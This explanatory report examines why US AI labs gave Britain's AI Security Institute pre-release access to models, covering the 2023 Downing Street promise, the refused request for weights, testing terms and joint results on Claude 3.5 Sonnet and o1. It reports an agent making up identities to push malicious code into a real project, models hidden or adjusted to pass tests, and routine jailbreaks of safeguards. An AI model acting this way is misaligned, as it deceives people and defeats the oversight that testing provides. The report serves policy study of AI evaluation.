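# Why US AI companies gave foreign governments access to unreleased models

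## Access to unreleased models and the reasons proposed for it

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. All three have let the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which opened in November 2023, test some of their models before customers could use them, an arrangement usually called pre-release or pre-deployment access. No British law requires it. Anthropic and OpenAI are American, and Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to Google, so in each case an American company is voluntarily giving a foreign government access. In July 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the institute was getting the recent core models of all three, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

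There are four competing explanations for why the companies gave this access. They may want the institute's technical expertise, or its access to classified knowledge about weapons and hackers. They may also want the goodwill of a government that could regulate them or help their business, or the reputation that comes with an outside check. Each motive would lead a company to share somewhat different things, with different governments, at different times, so it matters what a company has to share.

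### What a company can hand over

The most limited access a company can offer is a connection to the model running on the company's own computers. The tester sends questions and reads the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning, but cannot see the model's inner workings. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls this black-box access. Testers can use it to find out whether the model will give dangerous help and to look for jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request that get past the model's refusals. But they can try only a small fraction of the possible questions, and the results depend a lot on how good they are at asking, so a clean result is weak evidence that the model is safe. Providing this access takes staff time and may delay the launch somewhat.

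Ordinary models refuse many harmful requests, and separate filters block others, so a tester who meets a refusal can't easily tell whether the model can't explain how to grow a pathogen or has been trained not to. The company can get round this by switching off the filters, or by supplying a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse. The tester then learns roughly what the model could do for someone who had broken the safeguards. Sharing a model with reduced safeguards is riskier, though, because a dishonest tester could use it to help carry out a cyberattack.

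Even honest testers can run into trouble, so a company that gives them a model without its cyber filters is trusting their containment as well as their intentions. In late July 2026, eWeek reported, AISI ran 122 tests of hacking ability with the companies' cyber filters off and internet access on. In ten of those runs the models took 19 unauthorized actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 made up online identities and tried to persuade a maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm.

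Companies can also share information about the safeguards. At a minimum, they list the protections in place. With more access, testers get the filters' thresholds and error rates, or can probe a filter separately from the model it protects, so they can target weak points instead of guessing where they are. An attacker would want the same material. Charnock and colleagues add a subtler risk, that evaluators who work with several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. This applies strongly to AISI, which tests all the main rivals. It is unclear how much AISI learns about how the models are made. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that its researchers get no information about how companies train their models, while AISI claims "privileged access to their development approaches".

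The last kind of access is a copy of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds them can run and alter the model without the company's help. A tester could retrain it to bring out hidden abilities, examine its internal signals, and repeat old experiments long after the company had moved on to newer models. But the company could no longer withdraw access, as it can quickly do by cutting off a connection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that nobody can recall weights after their release. That warning is about publishing weights, and a government would presumably keep its copy secure, but if someone stole that copy, the company would be in much the same position.

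Testers can do much of what the weights would allow without having them. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and use a remote interface to show testers the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, let them train it further on chosen examples, or show them its internal activity. A skilled tester could still use the probabilities to work out the model's size and design. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists model theft and the reconstruction of training methods among the risks, with state-sponsored groups and competitors as the likely thieves. Google funded the paper, which covers private testers rather than governments, so it may favour the companies' concerns. Those concerns are still serious enough to explain why companies would resist a British request for weights, as they did after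 a 2023 promise that the two sides interpreted differently.

The length of a tester's access matters about as much as its depth. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model. They argue that evaluators given three weeks or less mostly find the obvious problems, because they have no time to build new tests or rerun the ones that failed.

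### The British and American testers

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street at which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, how fast their models were improving. Sunak launched it that November, at a summit at Bletchley Park, as the AI Safety Institute; it took its present name in February 2025. It has more than 100 technical staff, and its workforce comes from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The New York Times. Its budget is £66 million a year, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised an additional £120 million in October. Sources disagree about where it sits in government. Its own website still names the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* (July 2026) divided up that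 department's functions and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (September 2026) is consistent with the move. The institute can't compel a company to hand over a model or to hold one back. It doesn't certify models either. In *Our First Year* (2024), Ilott and Leung, then its director and chief technology officer, said that it never endorses a model's safety and that it keeps some results private because they are sensitive.

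The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It has about $10 million in funding for 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have submitted models to CAISI since 2024, and in May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to do the same. The Next Web describes the arrangement as voluntary and without any basis in statute.

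### What to expect if each reason is true

If the companies let AISI in because its staff find things that their own staff miss, they should let it in early, while there is still time to change the model, give it deep access, and fix what it finds. The premise is plausible. The New York Times reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, and that its red team, which attacks models to expose their weaknesses, got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. The team's leader, Xander Davies, said that the companies try to fix such problems and report back. He is describing the value of his own team, so a company's record of what it changed would be better evidence. Private evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Irregular also do related work, so a company's wish for skilled outsiders doesn't by itself explain why it would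 go to a foreign state.

Companies may give governments access because governments have classified knowledge. A government may know which steps in building a weapon most people fail at, or what hostile hackers can already do unaided. A tester with that knowledge can judge whether a model's answer would help an attacker or only sounds alarming. AISI has connections to agencies with this kind of knowledge. ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* describes plans for the institute to work with the national security community and build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre. Adam Beaumont, its interim director in May 2026, had been a top AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. If this is the reason, we would expect companies to give access to states with relevant secrets, whatever the size of their markets, and the tests to focus on weapons and hacking.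 France, a nuclear power with its own AI institute, would then be a stronger candidate than Singapore, which has an institute but no nuclear weapons. This is probably the hardest of the four reasons to check from outside, because neither side can fully publish a finding that rests on secret knowledge.

A company seeking goodwill would instead consider how much money it can make in a country and how likely that country is to legislate. By both measures the EU should get at least as much access as Britain, because its market is several times larger and it already has an AI law, whose code of practice commits signatories to giving outside evaluators adequate access. Within Britain, companies should give the most access when legislation looks closest. Ilott and Leung wrote in November 2024 that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing. Asked in October 2025 about binding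 powers for it, the government said existing regulators should oversee most AI systems, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). By July 2026 Narayan was declining to rule out a law, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, was calling for a regulator able to compel access, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). At the end of November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was still urging companies to be transparent rather than requiring it, and offered them the AI Security Institute's help with independent evaluation, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

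According to Lawfare, a lab that volunteers its models for testing by the US government may head off more onerous formal requirements. Companies also seem willing to pay for good relations with Britain. HM Treasury announced that OpenAI and Anthropic are supporting a new government biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. That is generous, though the credits presumably cost the companies less than their face value and also give British scientists access to the companies' models.

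Public backlash and regulation are separate concerns, though Lawfare mentions them together. A company that cares mainly about its reputation needs the public, its customers and its investors to hear about the tests, so it would likely announce them, name the institute and quote the more favorable findings. It would likely have little use for a secret test and be nervous about deep access, since a tester who looks harder is more likely to find something embarrassing. AISI isn't an ideal partner for such a company, because it withholds some results and refuses to call any model safe, but a record that a government tested the model may still be worth having.

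### Two rival explanations

Some people who run or work at these companies may believe that their models could be dangerous and want somebody outside to check. Sunak recalled the three lab heads telling him in 2023 that the pace had surprised even them. People and beliefs also move between companies and governments. Jade Leung, now the institute's vice-chair, led a governance team at OpenAI, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic who sold his stake after joining. If such beliefs explain the access, it should differ from company to company according to who is in charge, even where the companies face the same government and the same laws. A government's expertise, secrets or market can't easily explain why one American lab gives it more access than another does. Access based on belief should also continue when it is expensive and when nobody is watching.

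The other rival explanation is that American companies may share models with Britain because the US government allows or encourages it, and may stop when it objects. There were early signs of approval. The two countries' institutes signed an agreement in April 2024 and then ran several joint tests. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreigners, wherever they lived, access to its two strongest models, the University of Surrey reports. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 1 July. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. A House of Commons committee warned the following week that Britain might not be able to rely even on its allies for access, according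 to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). The White House also asked in 2026 for models to be withheld from Britain.

Unlike the other explanations, American permission explains why a company could share a model, but not why it wanted to. American pressure could explain both. In either case, access should change with relations between the two governments more than with anything AISI does.

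### Why motives are hard to infer

Company statements don't help much in choosing between these explanations, because a company that feared regulation would also say that it was working with AISI because it cared about safety. The statements are more useful as a source of facts, such as what a company shared and when. They also deserve more weight when they run against the company's interest, for example when it admits that testers had too little time. The institute has a budget to defend, so it too has reason to describe its work as indispensable.

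What companies do is better evidence of their motives than what they say, but one act can serve several motives. Suppose AISI finds a jailbreak a week before launch and the company fixes it. An engineer who worries about misuse welcomes the fix. The policy staff can mention it to a minister who is considering legislation, and the communications staff can include it in the system card, the document a company publishes with a model to report its tests and risks. All of them support giving AISI access next time, without having to agree on why.

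The useful cases are therefore the ones where the motives would have led to different decisions. A company might keep a test quiet when it could have publicized it, or refuse access to a country with a large market and strict laws while granting it to one with a smaller market and better experts. It might also have to decide whether to grant access despite an objection from Washington. There aren't many such cases, since a handful of companies and one foreign government account for most of what is known. The record is also skewed because outsiders learn of a test only if someone discloses it. Almost all the tests that companies arranged for publicity are known, but an unknown number of the others are not, so a simple count would overstate the importance of reputation.

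## The 2023 promise to the British government and the dispute over model weights

On 24 May 2023 Rishi Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in the cabinet room at 10 Downing Street. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives the fullest account of the meeting and the bargaining that followed. The four men talked politely about what AI could do for the British economy until Sunak said he wanted to discuss the risks. He asked the others why they had signed a declaration treating AI as a risk on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. He also invited them to an AI safety summit that Britain would host in November, and got each of them to agree to let British officials test their newest models before release. No other government had such an agreement at the time.

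One detail is doubtful because the well-known declaration of that kind, a single sentence about the risk of extinction from AI, came out on 30 May, six days after the meeting. Sunak may have heard about it in advance, or the two people who described this part of the meeting to TIME may have mixed up two conversations.

The joint statement from that day, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), does not mention pre-release access. The three CEOs agreed to work closely with the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new group of officials with £100 million of initial funding, which became AISI that November. So the companies either promised access privately or settled it over the next few weeks. Sunak seems to have asked for it, rather than the CEOs coming to London to offer it.

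Sunak announced the promise on 12 June, saying in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) that the labs would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". The labs had negotiated that wording with the government, and it committed them to very little. "Early" presumably meant before release, but it could have meant a month before or only a few hours. "Priority" needn't have meant before release at all, since a company could have honored it by giving British researchers access first on launch day. Nobody had specified which models the promise covered or what the researchers would be able to do with them.

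A week later, it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share, according to The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023). In *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, policy researchers Mulani and Whittlestone doubted that early access would give the government enough warning even if it worked. They wanted companies to report their computing power and test results before and during training, when a model was still months from release. Tech Monitor asked all three labs how the access would work. Only Anthropic answered, saying it supported Sunak's work and looked forward to collaborating.

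### The request for weights

Officials in Downing Street were also trying to work out what form the access would take. TIME describes three possibilities they had in mind. The labs might hand over the weights, or move their models onto government computers secure enough for questions about nuclear secrets or bioweapons. Or they might just send a link to a model running on their own machines, where the labs could see what the testers typed.

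The government interpreted the promise in the most ambitious way. In its first progress report that September, quoted in *[Linkpost] Frontier AI Taskforce*, the taskforce wrote that the companies had committed to "deep model access", a phrase Sunak hadn't used in June. It also wrote about getting the computing power for fine-tuning (training a finished model further) and interpretability research (studying how a model works inside). Having the weights is the most direct way to do either, though the taskforce could have practiced on models anyone can download.

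The British government asked for the model weights, and the companies refused. TIME reports three objections. The weights were the companies' most valuable intellectual property. The companies had spent millions of dollars protecting their models from theft, and a copy in a government building would give thieves another target. If Britain got the weights, other governments, including undemocratic ones, would ask for them too, and the companies would find it harder to refuse.

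The evidence for these objections is uneven. The Financial Times reported on the talks in late September, while they were still going on. *UK Seeks Greater Access to AI Companies’ Technology* (2023), Bloomberg Law's summary of that report, says the developers feared disclosing proprietary information and becoming targets for cyberattacks. An Anthropic spokesperson said on the record that sharing weights would have "significant security implications" and that the company was looking at providing the model through an API, a connection to its own servers, according to Information Age's *UK government calls for AI infrastructure access ahead of global summit*. The worry about other governments comes from TIME's later account, which doesn't attribute it to anyone by name. Still, it was the hardest of the three for Britain to answer, because stronger security and stricter contracts might have eased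 the fears about theft and trade secrets, but Britain couldn't promise that no other country would make the same demand.

Britain had also weakened its own case for getting a copy of the model weights. In September, while the government was negotiating for that copy, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before the summit. One of the nine subjects she listed was how they secured their weights.

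By November Britain had dropped the request. On the 8th Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had represented Sunak in preparing the summit, told MPs that Britain was not asking for full weights "at this stage" because it didn't need them (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). He argued that governments should test a model in the form the public would get. If a company was going to offer a chatbot, the government should test a chatbot, and if customers could fine-tune the model, the government should do so too. It needed to test the weights themselves only if the company planned to publish them. In private, officials conceded that it had been a mistake to ask for the weights.

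Clifford's principle is reasonable for judging what an ordinary criminal could do with a new chatbot, but it doesn't cover someone who steals the weights and retrains the model, or a model that behaves well in conversation and badly elsewhere. Still, Britain couldn't yet have made much use of the weights it gave up. TIME reported that in January 2025 AISI still had neither the infrastructure nor the right expertise to examine them. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, thought that some of the experiments that would give more confidence in a model's safety could only happen inside the labs, at least with the access AISI had then. He said AISI would "ask again, more intensely" if it built a team that could use the weights.

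Britain also had nothing to bargain with. Officials decided that good relations with the companies mattered far more than winning this argument, because Britain might lose the access it did have if they quarrelled. Irving told TIME that such a relationship is hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime".

### The terms of access

Without the weights, British testers would have to send their questions to the companies' computers. This worried Britain because the companies could normally read whatever passed through those computers. Some researchers feared that a company that had seen the tests could adjust its model to hide unsafe behavior and pass them. The questions would also have shown what the British state feared.

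The companies therefore agreed not to keep logs of the tests, even though they use logs to spot people misusing their models. Without logs, a company would struggle to notice if someone stole a tester's login and used it to plan an attack. It also couldn't study the questions that had got past its safeguards unless the institute chose to pass them on.

Clifford described the term a little differently. He told the MPs that Britain had "logging-free access", and explained that the companies wouldn't use British inputs in any future version of a model. That is a weaker promise than the one in TIME, since a company could keep it and still record every question. But he was answering an MP who had asked whether a model might learn from the tests, and he said he couldn't go into great detail, so the agreements may well have contained both promises. Either way, Britain probably had to take the companies'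 word for it, because a remote tester can't see what the server stores.

The companies also agreed that individual testers needn't identify themselves. AISI's teams included national security officials, some of whom presumably couldn't have their names in an American company's records. Names would also have revealed part of the test, because a company that saw a virologist log in could guess the subject. The companies would know that AISI was using the model but not which staff members were using it, so they had to trust the institute to vet its own staff.

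The testers would not enter any classified information. This protected British secrets in case the company carelessly broke its promise about logs or a hacker got into its systems. It also suited the companies, because state secrets would not pass through their commercial servers, and it removed the main reason for moving models onto government computers.

But some of the most important questions are about things that governments classify, so the testers used harmless substitutes. "Instead of asking about a dangerous virus, you can ask about some harmless virus," Irving told TIME. If the model can design advanced experiments with the harmless one, he argued, it can do the same with the dangerous one. This is plausible because much of the laboratory work is the same for both. Officials could also draw on classified knowledge when they chose the substitute and judged the answers, without typing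 any of it.

The method is better for measuring a model's capabilities than for testing its safeguards. A model might explain the harmless virus in detail but refuse to discuss the dangerous one, and testing that refusal requires asking about the dangerous one. A substitute can also lack the features unique to the real weapon, which are likely to be the ones governments keep secret. AISI ran tests of this kind on Google's Gemini Ultra, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

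### The agreement at Bletchley Park

When Clifford spoke to the MPs, the two sides still hadn't finished the detailed access agreements. He called them "very complex documents" because they involved commercial secrets, intellectual property and security. A week earlier, on 1 and 2 November, Sunak had brought governments and companies together at Bletchley Park to make a broader promise.

The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the chair of the second day's session, covers the testing. The European Union and ten countries took part: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Clifford counted nine, treating Google and Google DeepMind as one. China attended the summit, but Britain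 didn't invite it to this session. Clifford explained that the testing was "quite intrusive" and that the countries involved needed shared values and a history of security cooperation.

The participants "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society. The developers remained responsible for designing and running safety tests. Governments planned to build up their own testing teams, develop common methods, and share results, when it was safe to do so, with countries where a model would be in use. They also recognized that they had a growing role in ensuring that outsiders tested models before and after deployment. The statement sets no deadline or minimum level of access, and it gives governments no power to stop a release.

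Governments' role in testing applied to models "developed within their countries", and for OpenAI and Anthropic that country is the United States. Other governments could help "as appropriate" if they had aligned interests and relevant capabilities, and every government remained responsible for protecting its own citizens from models in use in its country. None of this gave Britain a claim to see an American model before release, so its access still depended on the June promise and on the agreements that Clifford said were unfinished.

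British officials described the result in stronger terms. In its overall summary of the summit, the UK government said that the companies and a number of countries had agreed to "state-led testing of the next generation of models before they are ...". Sunak called it a "historic agreement" in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023). Clifford told the MPs that the companies had agreed to work with governments, including national security staff, on testing before release. But when committee member Dawn Butler pressed him, he said that the agreement wasn't a law and that the parties could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

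### Why the companies agreed

When the companies agreed to give the British government access in May 2023, its team barely existed, so technical skill can hardly have been the attraction. Ian Hogarth, who took over the taskforce that summer, said in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) that he found one researcher in the technology department with a background in machine learning, who had dropped out of a PhD to advise the minister. Eleven weeks later, in mid-September, Hogarth had ten people with expertise in frontier AI and was hiring against private employers who paid ten times as much. The taskforce's progress report, the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), quoted Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, saying in May that nobody in government could get the technology right. The companies may have expected the British to become good at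 testing. They may also have wanted help from the security agencies, which knew more than they did about weapons and hackers.

Fear of British law doesn't explain much either. In the joint statement after the Downing Street meeting, the government described its approach to regulation as deliberately "agile", and the participants discussed voluntary measures. In November a senior official, Emran Mian, told MPs that the government saw no need for an AI bill. The companies couldn't have known in May how long this approach would last, but Sunak wasn't threatening them with legislation.

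The companies were more concerned about rules elsewhere. The EU was drafting its AI Act, and earlier in May Altman and Amodei had joined the heads of Microsoft and Google at a White House meeting on responsible AI. Sunak told London Tech Week that he wanted Britain to become the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. The companies had reason to want good relations with a prime minister who meant to lead the international discussion and preferred voluntary promises. They also had business reasons to cooperate with Britain. Google DeepMind was already based in London, and The Decoder's *UK government gains access to OpenAI and DeepMind's AI models* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently set up their European headquarters in Britain.

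Helping Britain also did not put the companies at odds with Washington. At Bletchley, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said that the new American institute would work "in lockstep" with the British one.

Anthropic's reply to the British government that autumn suggests what it hoped to gain. It answered Donelan's request in a letter of 5 October, later published as *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries*. The letter covered all nine subjects, among them outside testing, information sharing and the security of weights. In its answer on the first subject, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic wrote that it was "heartened" that Britain wanted developers to tighten their safety measures as their models became more capable. It had published such a policy on 19 September, committing to pause or delay its models if its safety procedures fell behind,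 and it wanted every frontier developer to adopt one. In *Policy Recap Q4 2023*, Anthropic said it hoped that its policy could be a "prototype for potential regulatory approaches".

Anthropic probably gave these answers partly out of sincere worry and partly because it wanted rules that resembled its existing practices and also bound its competitors. Britain also wasn't asking for much. *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, a forum post from that October, called most of the government's requests fine but said independent risk assessments were "glaringly missing". It said none of the companies' policies were close to adequate.

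The lab heads' own warnings would also have made it awkward to back out of the promise. By the time Sunak announced it in June, all three had signed the declaration about pandemics and nuclear war. That same week, Mulani and Whittlestone quoted a recent interview in which Altman said he wanted government to have "much more insight into what companies like ours are doing". Hassabis told the audience at London Tech Week that people had to study these systems before governments could "put the guardrails in place". In November, when the access agreements were still unfinished, Amodei said the government's ability to measure and monitor models was critical to managing their risks.

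The setting may have helped. Sunak asked the three rivals in person, as they sat on the same side of a table, and invited them to the summit in the same conversation. Nothing suggests that he made the invitation conditional on access, but none of the three would have wanted to be the one who refused. Because all three agreed, none would lose time to the other two, which mattered more than it had a year earlier. Clifford told the MPs that OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no significant rival, and that the pressure to release its next model early would be very large.

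Sunak became a paid adviser to Anthropic in 2025 and said he would give the pay to charity. ACOBA, the committee that vets the jobs of former ministers, found no sign of a personal relationship between him and the company while he was in office. According to its *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* (2025), he never met the company alone during that time, and the Cabinet Office knew of no decision of his that was specific to Anthropic. The letter doesn't discuss the 2023 access promise, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind made it too, so it wasn't a favor to or from Anthropic in particular.

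The simplest explanation may be that the companies agreed because the promise required almost nothing of them. It was vague, they had helped to write it, and they could settle later what it meant. When Britain took it to include the weights, a much larger concession that they couldn't reverse, they refused and suffered no visible consequences. The refusal shows how far they were willing to go for Britain's goodwill in 2023, but it doesn't prove that their concern about safety was false, since a company that feared its models would also want as few copies of the weights as possible. Even the less demanding kind of access would require little of them until they had new models ready to launch, and Clifford didn't expect the next generation until 2024.

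## Gemini Ultra, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1: the first tests before release

The first major models after Bletchley came out in early 2024, and only Google seems to have kept the promise straight away. Three people who knew about the test told TIME that AISI tested Gemini Ultra before its release. Two of them said the test found no significant risks that weren't already known. Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March, when it was the most powerful language model open to the public, without giving AISI time to test it first.

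The account of Claude 3 comes second-hand from the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, which summarized an April 2024 Politico report. According to that summary, OpenAI and Meta hadn't shared models before release either. Some readers of the newsletter doubted that the companies had ever made a firm promise, and one suspected that Politico had read too much into the vague Bletchley statement. Another replied that none of the companies had denied making a commitment when Politico asked, and concluded that they had broken the spirit of an agreement whose details nobody had published. That conclusion seems about right, given how loosely the 2023 promise was worded.

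Ian Hogarth wrote in UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (May 2024) that the institute had tested one frontier model before its release. He didn't name it, but it was almost certainly Gemini Ultra. On 21 June, Hersey wrote in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute* (2024) that AISI had apparently received models only from Google DeepMind and from Anthropic, which had shared the model it launched that day. If so, OpenAI released GPT-4o in May without AISI testing it first.

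British MPs couldn't find out much more. On 17 April Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons science and technology committee, asked Michelle Donelan whether AISI had seen the models the companies were about to release, and whether developers had made the changes it requested. Donelan replied that the institute was testing models before and after release, but that she couldn't name them because the information was "highly commercially sensitive", according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2024). In May the committee said it was "concerned" by suggestions that AISI couldn't get unreleased models, Computer Weekly reported. It asked the government to name the models AISI had tested, summarize the findings and say what the developers had changed as a result.

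### Why testing before release was hard

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Others at the labs said it might expose trade secrets or delay launches. The tests that AISI ran later in 2024 show that these difficulties were real.

The main problem is time, because testing has to fit between the day the model is nearly finished and the day the company wants to launch it. In the autumn 2024 tests, staff first tried the model on practice tasks and read through the results by hand, looking for faults in their own software that might be holding it back. Then they fixed the faults, ran the full set of tests and wrote up their findings. With OpenAI's o1 they had to do much of this twice, because the early version they were given often made mistakes when using software tools. If the company gives access earlier,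 the testers get a model that differs from the one the public will use, but later access leaves less time for them to test it and for the company to act on what they find.

AISI's methods were also new. It published its list of planned tests only in February 2024, a month before Claude 3 came out, and was still having trouble with them that autumn. In their full report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) disclosed that the British team hadn't run some tasks as many times as planned. The team may also have recorded some technical faults as failures by the model. An Anthropic manager deciding in February whether to delay a launch for such tests could reasonably have wondered how much the tests would reveal.

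Both sides were also short of people. AISI had just over 30 technical researchers by May. At the company, the engineers needed to set up a government's access were presumably also getting the model ready for customers. The secrecy Britain had negotiated made it harder to work together, because a company that kept no logs of the tests couldn't check them to see what had gone wrong.

But Google faced most of the same difficulties and still let AISI test its model. Anthropic did too, three months after releasing Claude 3. The obstacles explain why a company would want to delay testing, but they didn't make testing impossible, and a company that cared enough about it could have moved its launch date.

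### Testing for two governments at once

In April 2024 Donelan and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum of understanding between AISI and CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute. The two institutes agreed to test models jointly, exchange staff, and share research and access to models, according to UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*.

This arrangement answered the practical objection that if Britain, the United States and other countries each wanted to test a model before launch, a company would have to set up access several times, explain the same model to several teams and wait for the slowest. Hogarth hoped that a network of institutes would make it "simpler for frontier AI companies to engage with countries" on testing. The arrangement also made sharing with Britain less awkward for an American company, since its own government would see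 the results.

Anthropic was the first to use the arrangement. AISI tested a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared its results with CAISI under the memorandum, according to Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, published at the launch in June. Anthropic's safety policy didn't require a full round of testing, because the model wasn't a big enough improvement over Claude 3. Anthropic tested it anyway, explaining that it still had a lot to learn about how to run such tests and how often. A smaller upgrade was a sensible model to practice on with outside testers, since it was less likely to reveal a serious problem. That may be part of why AISI got access to this model and not Claude 3.

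AISI may have had only limited access to the model. Anthropic wrote that it had used "internal research techniques" to get answers that the model would normally refuse to give. The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* took the word "internal" to mean that AISI didn't have those techniques and got only the shallowest kind of access. That is a guess based on one word, but it is plausible because Anthropic had good reason to mention deeper access if it had given any.

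On 29 August the American government's CAISI announced its own memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, which would give it access to their major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. CAISI planned to work closely with AISI when suggesting safety improvements to the companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding, so the American government had no more power over the companies than the British one did.

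Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it had formal agreements with both institutes and had given them early access to a research version of its new model, o1. Anthropic had shared a model with Britain two months before it had any agreement with the American government, while OpenAI apparently shared nothing with Britain until the American government was also involved. This is some evidence that American approval mattered to OpenAI, but the company was also under a lot of other pressure that summer.

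### What the joint tests found

The two institutes published their first joint results in November 2024, on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released on 22 October. They published results on o1 in December. Each institute ran its own tests, and they compared methods and helped each other interpret the results. They gave each model's developer their preliminary findings before launch.

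The testers examined the upgraded Sonnet on biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. For o1 they left out safeguards. Most of the tests used the model as an agent. The testers gave it a goal and some software tools, and it took steps until it succeeded or ran out of them. To judge whether a new model made much difference, they ran the same tests on models that people could already use. They compared the upgraded Sonnet with its own June version and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, and they compared o1 with those three and the upgraded Sonnet. They didn't run every model on every test.

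The table gives the main scores from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, and from the two full reports. In the hacking tests, a model got credit for a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. In the test on improving an AI model, 0% means no improvement and 100% means the largest improvement humans had achieved.

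| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (CAISI) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking, technical non-expert level (AISI) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, apprentice level (AISI) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving an AI model (CAISI) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (AISI) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
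| General reasoning (AISI) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The upgraded Sonnet was only somewhat better than its rivals at several things, and o1 was about as good as the models already available, except that it solved three cryptography challenges that none of the others could.

Many of the differences are too small to mean much. AISI had only 14 hacking tasks at apprentice level (one to three years of professional experience), so one more success or failure moves the score by about seven points. The upgraded Sonnet scored 36% on these tasks in the first report and 46% in the second. The full o1 report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) also contains an error, giving o1's score at this level as 46% in the summary and 36% in the results. The lower number is probably right, because NIST's summary also gives 36%.

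CAISI and AISI both tested the models on biology, but only CAISI, the American institute, published its results. It gave the models multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. The upgraded Sonnet did worse than human experts on most kinds of question, but with software tools it did slightly better than them on questions about DNA and protein sequences.

Both institutes could routinely bypass the upgraded Sonnet's safeguards and get it to answer requests it should have refused, often with jailbreaks that were already public. An attack that AISI had developed against the June version still worked unchanged on the October version, though less reliably. If AISI had shown it to Anthropic in the summer, Anthropic had not fixed the problem by the autumn. The institutes added that other companies' models had similar weaknesses.

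The institutes called their findings preliminary and said they had had a "limited period" of access, without giving the number of days. They expected ordinary users, with more time, to get more out of the models and to find better ways around the safeguards. AISI wrote that it couldn't estimate the upper limit of o1's capabilities. The version of o1 it tested also lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned to add before release.

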